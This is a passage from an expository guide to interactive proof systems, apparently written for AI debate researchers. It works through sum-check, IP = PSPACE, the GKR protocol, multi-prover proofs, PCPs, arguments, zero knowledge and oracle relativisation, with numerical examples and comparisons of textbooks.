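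For the first message, summing over x₃ turns the factor 1 − x₃ into 1. Summing over x₂ then gives X + 1, where X stands for x₁. The honest run with challenges 5, 7 and 10 is as follows.

| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Challenge | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 − 4Y | 5 + 1 = 6 | 7 | −23 |
| 3 | −23(1 − Z) | −23 + 0 = −23 | 10 | 207, which is 5 |

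The last claim is that p(5, 7, 10) = 5. The verifier can check this herself because she has the formula. She computes (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 10) = (−23)(−9) = 207, which is 5 modulo 101, and accepts.

The challenge lets her test both halves of a split at once. A straight-line polynomial s satisfies s(r) = (1 − r)·s(0) + r·s(1), so the claim after the first round is −4 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 6, a weighted mixture of the counts for x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1. If either count is wrong, the mixture is wrong for almost every r. An exercise in *Interactive proof systems* (2017), notes from HSE University in Moscow, describes a protocol in which the verifier instead checks both s(0) and s(1) in the next round. Students have to find the flaw, which is that the number of claims doubles every round.

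Now let the prover claim 4. He can't send X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add to 3, so he sends 2X + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0. If the challenge is 0, which happens with probability 1/101, the next claim is true and he can answer honestly from then on. With any other challenge, he has another false claim to defend. The example below shows one way he might continue.

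| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Challenge | Next claim | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 + Y | 5 + 6 = 11 | 7 | 12 | −23 |
| 3 | 12(1 − Z) | 12 + 0 = 12 | 10 | −108, which is 94 | 5 |

He passes every check until the end, when the verifier computes p(5, 7, 10), gets 5 instead of 94 and rejects.

### The general error bound

The same argument works for any polynomial with n variables and degree at most d in each. Suppose that the claim at the start of a round is false. If the prover sends the true polynomial, its values at 0 and 1 don't add up to the claim, and the verifier rejects at once. If he sends a different polynomial of degree at most d, it agrees with the true one at no more than d points, so the next claim is true with probability at most d/|F|. He has n chances to be lucky, and his total chance of success is at most

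nd/|F|.

In the example this bound is 3 × 1/101, or about 2.97%. It is nearly exact, since a prover who uses all three chances succeeds 2.94% of the time. Arora and Barak show by induction a slightly sharper bound, that the verifier catches a false claim with probability at least (1 − d/|F|)ⁿ.

The verifier must also check the degree of every message. Without that check, the prover could send X + 2 − X¹⁰⁰. By Fermat's little theorem, X¹⁰⁰ is 1 modulo 101 for every X except 0, so this polynomial equals X + 1 everywhere except at 0, where it is 2 instead of 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and the lie goes undetected with probability 100/101.

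The error is tiny for realistic formulas. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three variables each has a polynomial of degree at most 1,200. With a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, a cheating prover succeeds with probability below 10⁻²⁴. The protocol takes only 100 short rounds, but the prover may have to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ values. If the claimed count is zero, the protocol proves that no assignment satisfies the formula, so every problem in coNP has an interactive proof.

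### Quantifiers and the degree explosion

TQBF formulas begin with "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers, so counting satisfying assignments is no longer enough to decide whether they are true. The natural approach is to turn the quantifiers into arithmetic too. "For all x" becomes the product f(0)·f(1), and "there exists x" becomes f(0) + f(1) − f(0)·f(1), the rule for "or". The prover then claims that the whole expression equals 1, and the verifier removes one quantifier per round.

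Products can make the degree too large for this plan to work. For example, *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2007) puts n "for all" quantifiers, for y₁ to yₙ, in front of x + yₙ. The innermost one gives x(x + 1). Each of the others squares the result, because it contains none of their variables, so the final polynomial is x(x + 1) raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. Its degree is 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten quantifiers and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. The prover could not write down such a polynomial, and the error bound would be useless because the degree would exceed the size of the field.

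#### Repair by linearisation

The formula's truth depends only on the polynomial's values when each variable is 0 or 1, and x² = x at both. The protocol can therefore linearise the polynomial in each remaining variable before every quantifier. Linearisation replaces P(x) with the straight line x·P(1) + (1 − x)·P(0), so a quantifier can raise the degree in each variable to at most 2 before the next linearisation reduces it to 1.

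Each linearisation gets its own round, and these rounds are the part of the proof that confuses newcomers most. The formula "for all x there exists y such that x differs from y" is small enough to show one. The polynomial x + y − 2xy is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they match. Applying "there exists y" gives

h(x) = x + (1 − x) − x(1 − x) = x² − x + 1.

This polynomial has degree 2, but it equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so linearising it gives the constant 1. "For all x" then multiplies the values at 0 and 1, which gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the formula is true. The protocol, again modulo 101, starts with the outermost operator and works inward.

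1. **For all x.** The prover sends the constant polynomial 1. The verifier checks that 1 × 1 = 1 and picks x = 5. The claim is now that the linearised version of h equals 1 at 5.
2. **Linearisation in x.** The prover sends h itself, X² − X + 1. The verifier linearises it at 5 and gets 5 × h(1) + (1 − 5) × h(0) = 5 − 4 = 1, as claimed. She then discards the 5 and picks a new value, x = 7. Since 49 − 7 + 1 = 43, the claim is now h(7) = 43.
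3. **There exists y.** The prover sends 7 − 13Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 7 and −6. The verifier checks that 7 − 6 − 7 × (−6) = 43 and picks y = 10. The claim is now 7 − 130 = −123, which is 79.

Finally, she computes 7 + 10 − 140 = −123 from the original polynomial and accepts.

The new value in step 2 is essential because the verifier has only checked that the prover's polynomial gives the right combination of its values at 0 and 1, and a false polynomial can pass that check. She tests the polynomial by evaluating it at a new random point, as in ordinary sum-check.

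Slides from the Indian Institute of Science by Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *IP=PSPACE*, work out the cost. A formula with n variables needs n rounds for the quantifiers and n(n + 1)/2 for the linearisations, or n(n + 3)/2 in all. For 100 variables this is 5,150 rounds. If the formula has m clauses of three variables, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most

(3mn + n²)/p,

where p is the prime. The term 3mn comes from the innermost linearisations, which the verifier applies to the original polynomial before its degree has come down. With 100 variables and 400 clauses the numerator is 130,000, so a prime of about 13 million already brings the error down to 1%. This prime can be far smaller than in the counting protocol, because the rule for "there exists" keeps the true value of the whole expression at 0 or 1.

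TQBF is complete for PSPACE, so the protocol gives every problem in PSPACE an interactive proof.

#### Repair by renaming variables

Arora and Barak's draft and Goldreich's *Primer* instead keep the degree low by changing the formula. In the draft, the prover and verifier replace every variable x with a new copy x′ after each "for all". They add "there exists x′" and the condition that x′ equals x, then use x′ from there on. Each variable passes through at most one "for all" before being replaced, so its degree doubles at most once. The new formula has on the order of n² variables, similar to the number of rounds with linearisation. Arora and Barak later remark that linearisation is another way to describe the same protocol.

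This version uses an ordinary sum for "there exists", as Bun's notes do, so it needs a prime that does not divide the value of a true formula. Arora and Barak let the prover choose the prime, while Goldreich lets the verifier choose it. The prover gains nothing by cheating in this choice, because a false formula has the value 0 modulo every prime. If the prover were instead claiming that the value is 0, he could choose a prime that divides the true value, so the verifier would have to choose the prime at random.

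### Why IP lies inside PSPACE

For the other direction, a program with polynomial memory must work out whether some prover could convince the verifier. This is difficult because the definition allows any prover, even one that no computer can simulate.

The program searches the tree of all possible conversations to find the best prover's chance of success. When the prover speaks, it takes the largest value among his possible messages, and when the verifier speaks, it averages over her messages, weighted by their probabilities. Searching one branch at a time keeps the memory polynomial. The same method works for a debate tree, except that the program takes the smallest value over the opponent's moves instead of an average. The program answers yes if the value at the root is at least 2/3 and no if it is at most 1/3.

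The program must not let the prover see the verifier's private coins. In the graph test with two copies of the four-point path, any graph the verifier might send could have come from either copy, so the prover's best reply is right half the time and the root has the value 1/2. A program that picked the best reply separately for each outcome of the coins would wrongly get 1. The HSE notes avoid this by grouping all the coin sequences that fit the conversation so far and choosing one reply for the whole group. In their worked example, the verifier tosses three coins and the best prover wins on six of the eight outcomes.

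Kumar and Gupta draw the same tree, but their pseudocode has a mistake. Their prover answers 0 if that gives him at least a 2/3 chance and otherwise answers 1, when he should pick whichever answer gives the higher chance. If 0 gave him a 60% chance and 1 gave him 10%, he would wrongly answer 1.

Together, the two directions imply that whenever the yes answers to a problem have interactive proofs, so do the no answers. Nobody knows a quick way to prove this by other means. An exercise in the HSE notes is to explain why the verifier can't simply swap "accept" and "reject". A prover can make her reject a true statement by sending nonsense, so after the swap he could "prove" the statement false. Debate avoids this problem because the two players can switch sides.

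### How the books present the proof

All four textbooks prove IP = PSPACE or a result that implies most of it, but their proofs differ. The table's entries for Arora and Barak are based on their free draft, and those for Goldreich are based on the *Primer*, a shorter version of his book's Chapter 9.

| | Sipser | Arora and Barak | Goldreich | Thaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Section 10.4 | Section 8.3 (8.5 in the draft) | Chapter 9 | Chapters 2 to 4 |
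| First use of sum-check | counting satisfying assignments | counting satisfying assignments | showing that a formula is unsatisfiable | the sum of any polynomial |
| "x or y" becomes | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) | x + y | x + y − xy |
| How the degree stays low | linearisation | renamed variables | a restricted kind of formula | matrix powers, without TQBF |
| IP inside PSPACE | full proof | exercise | proof through an optimal prover | half a proof and a reference |

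**Sipser** proves the easy direction first, then handles counting and finally TQBF. His book contains the whole theorem, while his MIT lectures stop at coNP. He presents an exponential version of the counting protocol first, so readers see what the polynomials are for before working with them. The free HSE notes follow his section closely and add exercises, which makes them a useful companion. Their first formula for linearisation swaps P(0) and P(1), but the formal definition on the next page is correct.

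**Arora and Barak** cover the same material in fewer pages. The proof is on pages 157 to 161 of the printed book, according to Mayr's slides for a complexity course. The counting protocol is complete and easy to follow. The step to TQBF is much more compressed in the draft, where they say only that "it can be seen" that renaming the variables keeps the degree at 2 or below. That step will be easier for readers who already know linearisation, for example from Bun's notes.

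**Goldreich** explains more of the reasons for each step. He first describes the protocol in words, as a way of removing one sum at a time, and then gives the algebra for a single round. He is the only one of the four to write out an expression whose degree explodes. But he states without proof that TQBF formulas can be put into the restricted form he needs, in which no variable appears on both sides of more than one "for all". On his web page *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, he recommends the *Primer* over his other expositions for readers in theoretical computer science.

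Goldreich's rule for "or" can confuse anyone who reads him alongside another book. It turns the example formula into (x₁ + x₂)(1 − x₃), which equals 2 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₃ is 0. The values then add up to 4 instead of 3, and the honest first message is 2X + 1, the same message that the dishonest prover sent above. The rule works for Goldreich's purpose because he only needs to know whether the sum is zero, but a reader who wants to count satisfying assignments needs one of the other rules.

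**Thaler** spends the most time on sum-check. Chapter 2 introduces comparing two polynomials at a random point, Chapter 3 states Schwartz–Zippel, and Section 4.1 describes the protocol both round by round and as a recursion, with a proof of soundness for each. His numerical example sums the polynomial 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ over all 0/1 inputs to get 12, and it includes a message of degree higher than 1. The example follows only an honest prover, so it is worth reworking it with a dishonest one.

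Thaler then omits the TQBF protocol and proves IP = PSPACE a different way in Section 4.5.5. A program that uses s bits of memory has roughly 2ˢ possible snapshots. Call the exact number N, and let A be the N × N matrix with a 1 in entry (i, j) if snapshot i leads to snapshot j in one step, and a 0 otherwise. One entry of Aᴺ shows whether the program gets from its starting snapshot to the accepting one.

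Each entry of Aᴺ is a sum of products of entries of Aᴺᐟ², so the prover can use sum-check to reduce a claim about Aᴺ to claims about Aᴺᐟ². The midpoint game that shows TQBF is complete uses the same halving. Each halving leaves the verifier with two values to check, at different points. To avoid doubling the work, the prover sends a polynomial that gives the values along the line through both points, and the verifier tests it at one random point on that line. After about s halvings, only A is left, and the verifier can evaluate its polynomial quickly because each step of a program changes very little of its memory. Thaler omits the details of this evaluation.

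This route doesn't use quantified formulas, and the degrees stay low because each matrix gets a new polynomial of degree 1 in every variable. It also prepares readers for Thaler's later protocols for circuits. But readers must combine sum-check, matrix multiplication and polynomial extensions before they reach the theorem, while the TQBF proof adds only linearisation to what they already know. For the easy direction, Thaler shows how to compute a given prover's success rate but refers to a book by Dexter Kozen for the proof that a program can find the best prover.

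Sipser's section is the best first reading for the whole theorem because it proves both directions and does not depend on any other book. Thaler's Section 4.1 is a better introduction for readers who want only sum-check, which is enough for many uses of the protocol in the single-prover papers. Arora and Barak's version works best as a second reading or a summary, and Goldreich's suits readers who can follow the algebra but do not yet see the motivation for it.

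## Efficient provers, several provers and proofs read in a few places

IP = PSPACE shows what a prover with unlimited computing power can prove, but no real machine could do that prover's work. Thaler points out that even when a computer can solve a problem in polynomial time with very little memory, proving the answer through TQBF takes the prover more than polynomial time. The single-prover oversight papers of 2026 therefore draw on later textbook chapters, in which the prover does little more work than running the computation.

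### Doubly-efficient proofs

In *doubly-efficient* proofs, as in doubly-efficient debate, the honest prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier runs much faster, and only a cheating prover has unlimited computing power. Goldreich's *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2017) requires the verifier's running time to be almost proportional to the length of the input.

Some of these proofs need only one message. For example, to prove that every worker in a firm can have a suitable job, the prover can find such an assignment in polynomial time and send it to the verifier, who can check it quickly.

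It is harder to prove that something does not exist. Suppose a prover claims that no three of 1,024 people are all friends with each other. Let A(i, j) be 1 if i and j are friends and 0 otherwise. The claim is that the sum of A(i, j)·A(j, k)·A(i, k) over all i, j and k is 0. To use sum-check, the verifier needs a polynomial in place of the table A. She writes each person's number in 10 bits, treats each bit as a variable, and uses the *multilinear extension* of A, the only polynomial that has degree at most 1 in each variable and matches the table when every variable is 0 or 1.

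Sum-check then takes 30 rounds, working modulo a prime larger than the number of triples. The prover adds up about a billion terms, while the verifier only goes through the table's million entries to evaluate A at three random points. Thaler's Section 4.3 works through this protocol for counting triangles in a network. Goldreich gives a similar protocol for groups of any fixed size t. He cites the Exponential Time Hypothesis as part of the evidence that finding such groups is hard, but the protocol does not depend on the hypothesis.

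### The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended this approach from particular problems to any computation that a shallow circuit can carry out. Their method is usually called the GKR protocol. The circuit has its output at the top and its inputs at the bottom, and each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below.

MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026) begin with a simple protocol that fails. The prover states the values of the two gates that feed the output, and the verifier picks one at random to check the same way, continuing down to the inputs. This has the same weakness as following one random branch when counting satisfying assignments, and with 20 layers the verifier might catch a lie only one time in a million.

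The GKR verifier instead asks about a whole layer at once. Let Wᵢ be the multilinear extension of the list of gate values in layer i, where layer 0 is the output. For any point z,

Wᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, b, c)·(Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c)·Wᵢ₊₁(b)·Wᵢ₊₁(c)],

where b and c range over all the gates in the layer below. The polynomial addᵢ describes the wiring. It is 1 if gate z adds gates b and c, and 0 for any other three gates. The polynomial multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Because the right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 inputs, sum-check can reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the next.

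#### A small circuit

With inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, one gate in the middle layer computes 1 + 2 = 3, another computes 3 × 4 = 12, and the output gate multiplies the results to get 36. The extension of the middle layer is W(b) = 3 + 9b, which is 3 at b = 0 and 12 at b = 1. The output gate multiplies gate 0 by gate 1, so its wiring polynomial is (1 − b)c. The prover claims that (1 − b)·c·W(b)·W(c) adds up to 36 over the four 0/1 choices of b and c. The arithmetic is modulo 101, as in the earlier sum-check examples.

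| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Challenge | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12(1 − B)(3 + 9B) | 36 + 0 = 36 | b = 5 | −2304, which is 19 |
| 2 | 10C(3 + 9C) | 0 + 120 = 120, which is 19 | c = 7 | 4620, which is 75 |

The verifier needs W(5) and W(7) to check the last claim, but she has not computed the middle layer. The prover tells her that W(5) = 48 and W(7) = 66, and she confirms that (1 − 5) × 7 × 48 × 66 is 75 modulo 101.

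The verifier now has two claims about the middle layer. As in Thaler's proof of IP = PSPACE, the prover merges them by sending a polynomial, 48 + 18T, for W along the line through the two points. This polynomial gives the two claimed values, 48 at T = 0 and 66 at T = 1. She picks T = 10 (the point b = 25), which leaves one claim, that W(25) = 228, or 26 modulo 101. Another sum-check turns this into a claim about the extension of the inputs, 1 + 2u + v, which she can evaluate without help.

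Thaler warns against the common misreading that the verifier checks one random gate in each layer. That check would usually miss a single wrong gate in a large layer. In the example, W(25) equals −24 × 3 + 25 × 12, so a mistake in either gate would change its value.

#### Costs and limits

For a circuit with S gates, d layers and n inputs, the protocol's number of rounds is proportional to d log S, and the verifier's time is roughly n + d log S. The prover's time was a large polynomial in S in the original version, but later versions reduce it to a constant multiple of S.

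MIT estimates that a proof for 2²⁰ gates in 20 equal layers contains a few hundred numbers. Counting every message in Thaler's version gives about 2,300 numbers, still far fewer than the million gates. With a prime near 2⁶¹, a cheating prover succeeds less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

These bounds hold if the verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials quickly, even though those polynomials describe the whole circuit. This is easy when the wiring follows a regular pattern. For other circuits that a program with very little memory can generate, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum have the prover supply the values and prove them correct with a second protocol. Goldreich instead applies the original protocol to a larger circuit that first builds the given circuit and then runs it. The larger circuit has regular wiring, but this simplification multiplies the number of rounds by about log n.

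The protocol saves little when each step of a long computation depends on the last, because such a computation has a deep circuit. A 2016 protocol by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum covers many of these cases. It uses a constant number of rounds for any polynomial-time program whose memory is below the square root of the input length. Goldreich also proves that a problem can have a doubly-efficient proof only if it can be solved in randomised polynomial time, and also in memory almost proportional to the input length.

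MIT's notes are the easiest introduction, but they are a rough draft, and their numerical example omits the prover's polynomials. Thaler's Section 4.6 gives the full protocol and the fast prover. Goldreich is better on the wiring problem and on what such proofs can and cannot do. Jin's *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (2024) follows the original paper, which helps anyone who wants to read that paper.

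The notation differs between these sources. Thaler labels gates with bits, while Goldreich uses digits with about log n possible values. The MIT version keeps two claims per layer instead of using a line to merge them into one. It runs a sum-check for each claim with the same random challenges, so both end at the same two points in the next layer.

### Several separated provers

In *multi-prover interactive proofs*, the provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot hear each other's questions. Thaler compares the provers to suspects in separate interrogation rooms. Cross-examination in debate relies on the same separation.

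The colouring example from cross-examination also works without an opponent. Suppose four points are all linked to each other, and two provers, Carol and Dave, falsely claim that three colours are enough to give linked points different colours. The verifier picks one of the six links at random, asks Carol for the colours of both ends, and asks Dave for the colour of one end, also chosen at random.

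Dave hears only one point, so his possible answers form a fixed colouring in which at least one link has matching ends. When the verifier picks that link, Carol must either report matching colours or contradict Dave about at least one end. The verifier catches a contradiction at least half the time. She therefore has at least a 1/12 chance of catching them in each run, and about a 99% chance over 50 runs.

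Thaler's Section 8.1 generalises this argument. Suppose a verifier can check claims by reading ℓ places in a fixed, very long string, and rejects a false claim at least two thirds of the time whatever the string contains. The verifier can replace the string with two provers by asking Carol for all ℓ entries and Dave for one of them. Thaler says that each run catches cheating provers with probability at least 1/ℓ, but the argument proves only 2/(3ℓ), because Carol needs to contradict Dave only in runs that she would otherwise lose. The theorem is still correct, since Thaler's 3ℓ repetitions bring the cheaters' chance of success below 14%.

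Several provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of exactly the problems in NEXP, a theorem written MIP = NEXP. The colouring test is too weak to prove this because a colouring of a network of 2ⁿ points might have only one bad link, which the verifier would almost never pick. In Thaler's version, the provers encode the record of an exponentially long computation as a polynomial, so that one error changes almost every value. The verifier runs sum-check with one prover and asks the other for the polynomial's values along a random line to test whether its degree is low.

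The other direction is easier, because a machine that may guess and has exponential time can guess the provers' best answers to every question and then try every outcome of the verifier's coin tosses. Thaler's Section 8.5 gives both directions in under a page, but readers need Section 8.2 to follow the harder direction.

### Proofs that the verifier reads in a few places

Any multi-prover proof with one question per prover becomes a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) if someone writes down each prover's answer to every possible question. The verifier then reads a few places in this fixed string. With 40-bit questions, each prover's list of answers has more than a trillion entries, whereas a live prover computes only the answers the verifier requests. Thaler's two-prover construction turns PCPs back into multi-prover proofs.

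An *interactive oracle proof* (IOP) divides the long string into several messages, and the verifier sends random challenges between them. An IOP with a single message is a PCP, and if the verifier reads every message in full, it is an ordinary interactive proof. The "oracle" is a long message in which the verifier can look up one place at a time. Thaler introduces IOPs because PCPs take the prover so much work to produce.

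Both kinds of proof depend on the prover fixing each message before the verifier chooses where to look. A prover who made up entries on request could tailor each one to the questions already asked. Guan and colleagues prevent this by returning an AI prover to the same saved state before each question, which has much the same effect as putting provers in separate rooms.

In an *interactive proof of proximity*, the verifier does not read the whole input. She can easily miss a single wrong bit, so soundness only requires her to reject inputs that are far from every valid one. Suppose the input lists the results of a million safety tests, and the claim is that all of them passed. If she reads 1,000 random entries, she will almost certainly miss a single failure, but if 1% of the tests failed, she will miss all the failures less than once in 20,000 tries. She can check this simple property without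 a prover, but for more complicated ones a prover can help her avoid reading most of the input. Chen and colleagues use such proofs for robust computations, whose output does not change when a few oracle answers are wrong.

| Proof system | Prover supplies | Verifier reads | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | one long string | the input and a few places in the string | Thaler, Section 9.1 |
| IOP | several long messages | the input and a few places in each message | Thaler, Section 10.1 |
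| Proof of proximity | short messages | the messages and a few places in the input | Chen and colleagues, Section 3.4 |

Arora and Barak cover PCPs at greater length than Thaler, but mainly to show that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The traditional notation for PCPs therefore records how many random bits the verifier uses and how many places in the proof she reads. For oversight, the running times of the prover and verifier matter more. Arora and Barak is better for readers who want to understand the PCP theorem itself, while Thaler is enough for those who only need to know how a protocol uses a PCP.

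### Arguments and hash trees

*Arguments* are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing proofs of false statements may therefore exist, as long as finding one is computationally infeasible. Thaler defines arguments in Section 3.2.

The most useful example for a newcomer is Joe Kilian's 1992 construction, described in Section 9.2 of Thaler. The prover writes out a PCP but at first sends only a short *commitment* that fixes its contents. The verifier then tells the prover which places to reveal.

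The commitment is the root of a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short string, and nobody should be able to find a *collision*, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. The prover hashes the symbols of his proof in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains.

Thaler illustrates this with the 16 letters of "acommittedstring". To reveal the twelfth letter, t, the prover sends it with its neighbour s and three hashes from elsewhere in the tree. The verifier hashes s and t together, combines the result with the three hashes one at a time and compares the final hash with the root. For a proof with 2⁴⁰ symbols, the prover would send 39 hashes, or about 1.2 kilobytes if each has 256 bits.

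The prover would need a collision to reveal a different letter in the same place. A prover with unlimited computing power could find one, so the result is an argument, not a proof. The hash tree also doesn't guarantee that the committed string is a valid encoding. When a protocol needs the string to contain the values of a low-degree polynomial, the verifier must test this separately. A *polynomial commitment* binds the prover to a low-degree polynomial, and Thaler's Section 7.3 builds a simple version from a hash tree and a low-degree test. Chen and colleagues use polynomial commitments when the oracle itself is a low-degree polynomial.

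Arguments have weaker soundness than proofs but cover more problems. Goldreich notes that, if collision-resistant hash functions exist, every problem solvable in randomised polynomial time has a doubly-efficient argument, with no limit on memory or circuit depth. He also shows that any argument that is not also a proof would imply that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-size circuits. Nobody has proved that such problems exist, so some unproven assumption is unavoidable for now.

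Some applications also require an *argument of knowledge*. Suppose Alice publishes the hash of a password and later wants to show that she is the person who published it. She has to show that she knows a password with this hash. Proving that one exists may be worthless, because every possible hash might have one. The formal definition requires an efficient program, the *extractor*, that can recover the password by running Alice's side of the protocol repeatedly. The verifier can't do this because the verifier gets only one run. Thaler explains this in Section 7.4.

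### Zero knowledge

Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The definition makes this precise with a *simulator*, an efficient program that produces conversations like the real ones without talking to the prover. The verifier could run the simulator herself and learn anything she could have learned from the prover.

The test with the red and green balls has a simple simulator, which tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls and then writes down the correct answer. It can produce a convincing conversation even if the balls are the same colour, because it has the result of the coin toss. This does not help a cheating prover, who has to answer without knowing the result. In other protocols the simulator chooses the verifier's challenge first and makes up the earlier messages to fit.

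Like the graph test, the ball test is zero-knowledge only if the verifier follows the rules. Definitions therefore distinguish *honest-verifier* zero knowledge from the stronger kind that also covers dishonest verifiers. They also differ in how closely simulated conversations must match real ones, whether the verifier may have outside information, and whether the system is a proof or an argument. Thaler counts about 24 combinations, so it helps to check which one a theorem uses.

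The choice affects which problems a system can handle. In *statistical* zero knowledge, even an observer with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. Proofs with this property probably do not exist for NP-complete problems, so the later chapters of Thaler's book use arguments. Section 11.1 is a good introduction to the definitions.

### What to read in Thaler's book

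Thaler wrote mainly for people who build *SNARKs*, which are short, single-message arguments of knowledge now common in blockchains. The table lists the sections that a debate researcher needs, numbered as in the free draft of July 2023.

| Sections | Subject | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 3.1–3.5, 4.1 | random checks, definitions, extensions, sum-check | all the single-prover protocols of 2026 |
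| 4.5.2, 4.6 | the GKR protocol | Chen and colleagues |
| 7.3, 7.4 | hash trees, polynomial commitments, arguments of knowledge | the arguments of Chen and colleagues; Chiesa and colleagues |
| 8.1, 8.5 | several provers | cross-examination |
| 9.1, 9.2 | PCPs and Kilian's argument | Chiesa and colleagues |
| 10.1 | interactive oracle proofs | Guan and colleagues |
| 5.1, 11.1 | random oracles, zero knowledge | Chiesa and colleagues |

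The rest of Chapter 5 explains how to remove interaction from an argument, and Chapter 6 explains how to turn computer programs into circuits. Chapters 12 to 19 cover the cryptography and engineering of deployed systems. Readers need Chapters 14 to 16 only to build an efficient polynomial commitment, not to follow a paper that uses one.

Thaler's reading advice needs two changes for debate researchers. He suggests reading Chapter 19 straight after Chapter 3, but it compares SNARK designs, which no debate paper requires. He also lists Sections 4.2 to 4.5 as optional on a first reading, although the GKR section relies on Section 4.5.2 to merge two claims into one.

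The books also count rounds differently. Thaler counts a message and its reply as one round, while Arora and Barak count every message. Kilian's argument has four messages, so it takes two rounds by Thaler's count and four by theirs.

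## Oracles: when textbook theorems fail for human judgement

The proof systems in the textbooks assume that the verifier has a complete description of the computation she is checking. Debate papers treat the human judgement in that computation as an oracle, because a person can answer questions but nobody can write down the circuit that produces the answers. A theorem is safe to use in this setting if it *relativises*, meaning it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The 2018 debate theorem relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not, because of the last step of its protocol.

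### The step that needs an impossible answer

We can replace the first part of the formula from the sum-check example, (x₁ or x₂) and not x₃, with a question to a traveller. The formula becomes O(x₁, x₂) and not x₃, where x₁ is 1 if a holiday is cheap, x₂ is 1 if it is sunny, and O is 1 if the traveller would enjoy it. This traveller enjoys any holiday that is cheap or sunny, so O gives the same answers as "or". The verifier doesn't know that, and she can only describe a holiday to the traveller and hear yes or no.

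Three assignments still satisfy the formula, and an honest prover sends the same polynomials as before. With the challenges 5, 7 and 10, his last claim is that O(5, 7) × (1 − 10) equals 5 modulo 101. To check it, the verifier needs O(5, 7), but the traveller has no opinion about a holiday with a cheapness of 5 and a sunniness of 7. Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* (2008) that the verifier uses her description of the polynomial only in this last check. Every earlier step works with an oracle in the formula.

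The verifier can't trust the prover to supply the missing value, O(5, 7). In the dishonest run, where the prover claimed four satisfying assignments, his last claim was 94. If he tells her that O(5, 7) is 12, she computes 12 × (−9) = −108, which is 94 modulo 101, and accepts his false count.

She could work the value out from the traveller's real answers, using the multilinear extension:

O(5, 7) = 24·O(0,0) − 28·O(0,1) − 30·O(1,0) + 35·O(1,1) = −23.

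But this takes all four answers, and a question described by 100 bits would take 2¹⁰⁰ answers. Each answer affects the result, so leaving any out is risky. For example, if the traveller disliked holidays that are both cheap and sunny, the value would be −58.

### Why the formula game survives

In the TQBF game, the players only ever choose 0 or 1. Take the formula

∃x ∀y ∃z: O(x, y) and (y differs from z).

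Alice plays x = 1, Bob plays y = 0 and Alice plays z = 1. The judge then asks the traveller an ordinary question, about a cheap holiday without sun. Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true. The proof of this works backwards through the quantifiers and doesn't depend on what is inside the formula, so it still holds with an oracle.

TQBF also remains complete for PSPACE if its formulas may contain oracle calls. The midpoint game narrows a program's long computation down to one step, and if the program calls the oracle at that step, the formula contains the same call.

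The questions must be short enough for the judge to ask. Aaronson and Wigderson limit a program with polynomial memory to questions of polynomial length, because it could otherwise send exponentially long questions to parts of the oracle that no polynomial-time verifier can reach. Without this limit, IP = PSPACE and the debate theorem would both fail for a trivial reason.

### What complexity theorists proved about oracles

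Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that P equals NP relative to some oracles but not others. A proof that relativises holds relative to every oracle, so no such proof can settle P versus NP. Fortnow and Sipser's 1987 oracle ruled out relativising proofs of IP = PSPACE in the same way.

Fortnow and Sipser constructed their oracle to defeat interactive proofs, but Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP differs from PSPACE for almost every oracle, including one that answers each question by a coin toss. So human judgement might be less awkward than Fortnow and Sipser's oracle, and IP = PSPACE could still fail for it. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the number of n-bit questions with the answer yes is odd. A program with little memory can solve this by asking every question in turn and keeping track of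 one bit.

A verifier cannot reliably check that the count is odd, even with a prover's help. Suppose n is 40 and she asks at most a million of the roughly trillion possible questions. Then there is some question she asks with probability below one in a million. Changing the answer to that question makes the count even, but the prover can behave as if nothing had changed, and she will almost never notice. So if she accepted the claim more than two thirds of the time when it was true, she accepts it almost as often now that it is false.

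The failure extends to coNP and to systems with several provers that cannot communicate with each other. To show it for coNP, Chang and colleagues used almost the same table of random bits that Chiesa and colleagues later used to show that oversight cannot be zero-knowledge in general.

Chang and colleagues also describe a protocol with one prover that does relativise, which shows what an opponent contributes to a debate. It is the midpoint game, but the verifier chooses each half by tossing a coin instead of letting Bob choose. A true claim always passes. If the claim is false, at least one half is false in each round, so for a computation of 2²⁰ steps, the coin toss selects a false half in every round with probability at least 1/2²⁰. This is enough to decide every problem in PSPACE, for every oracle, if the definition only requires true claims to pass more than half the time and false ones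 less than half the time.

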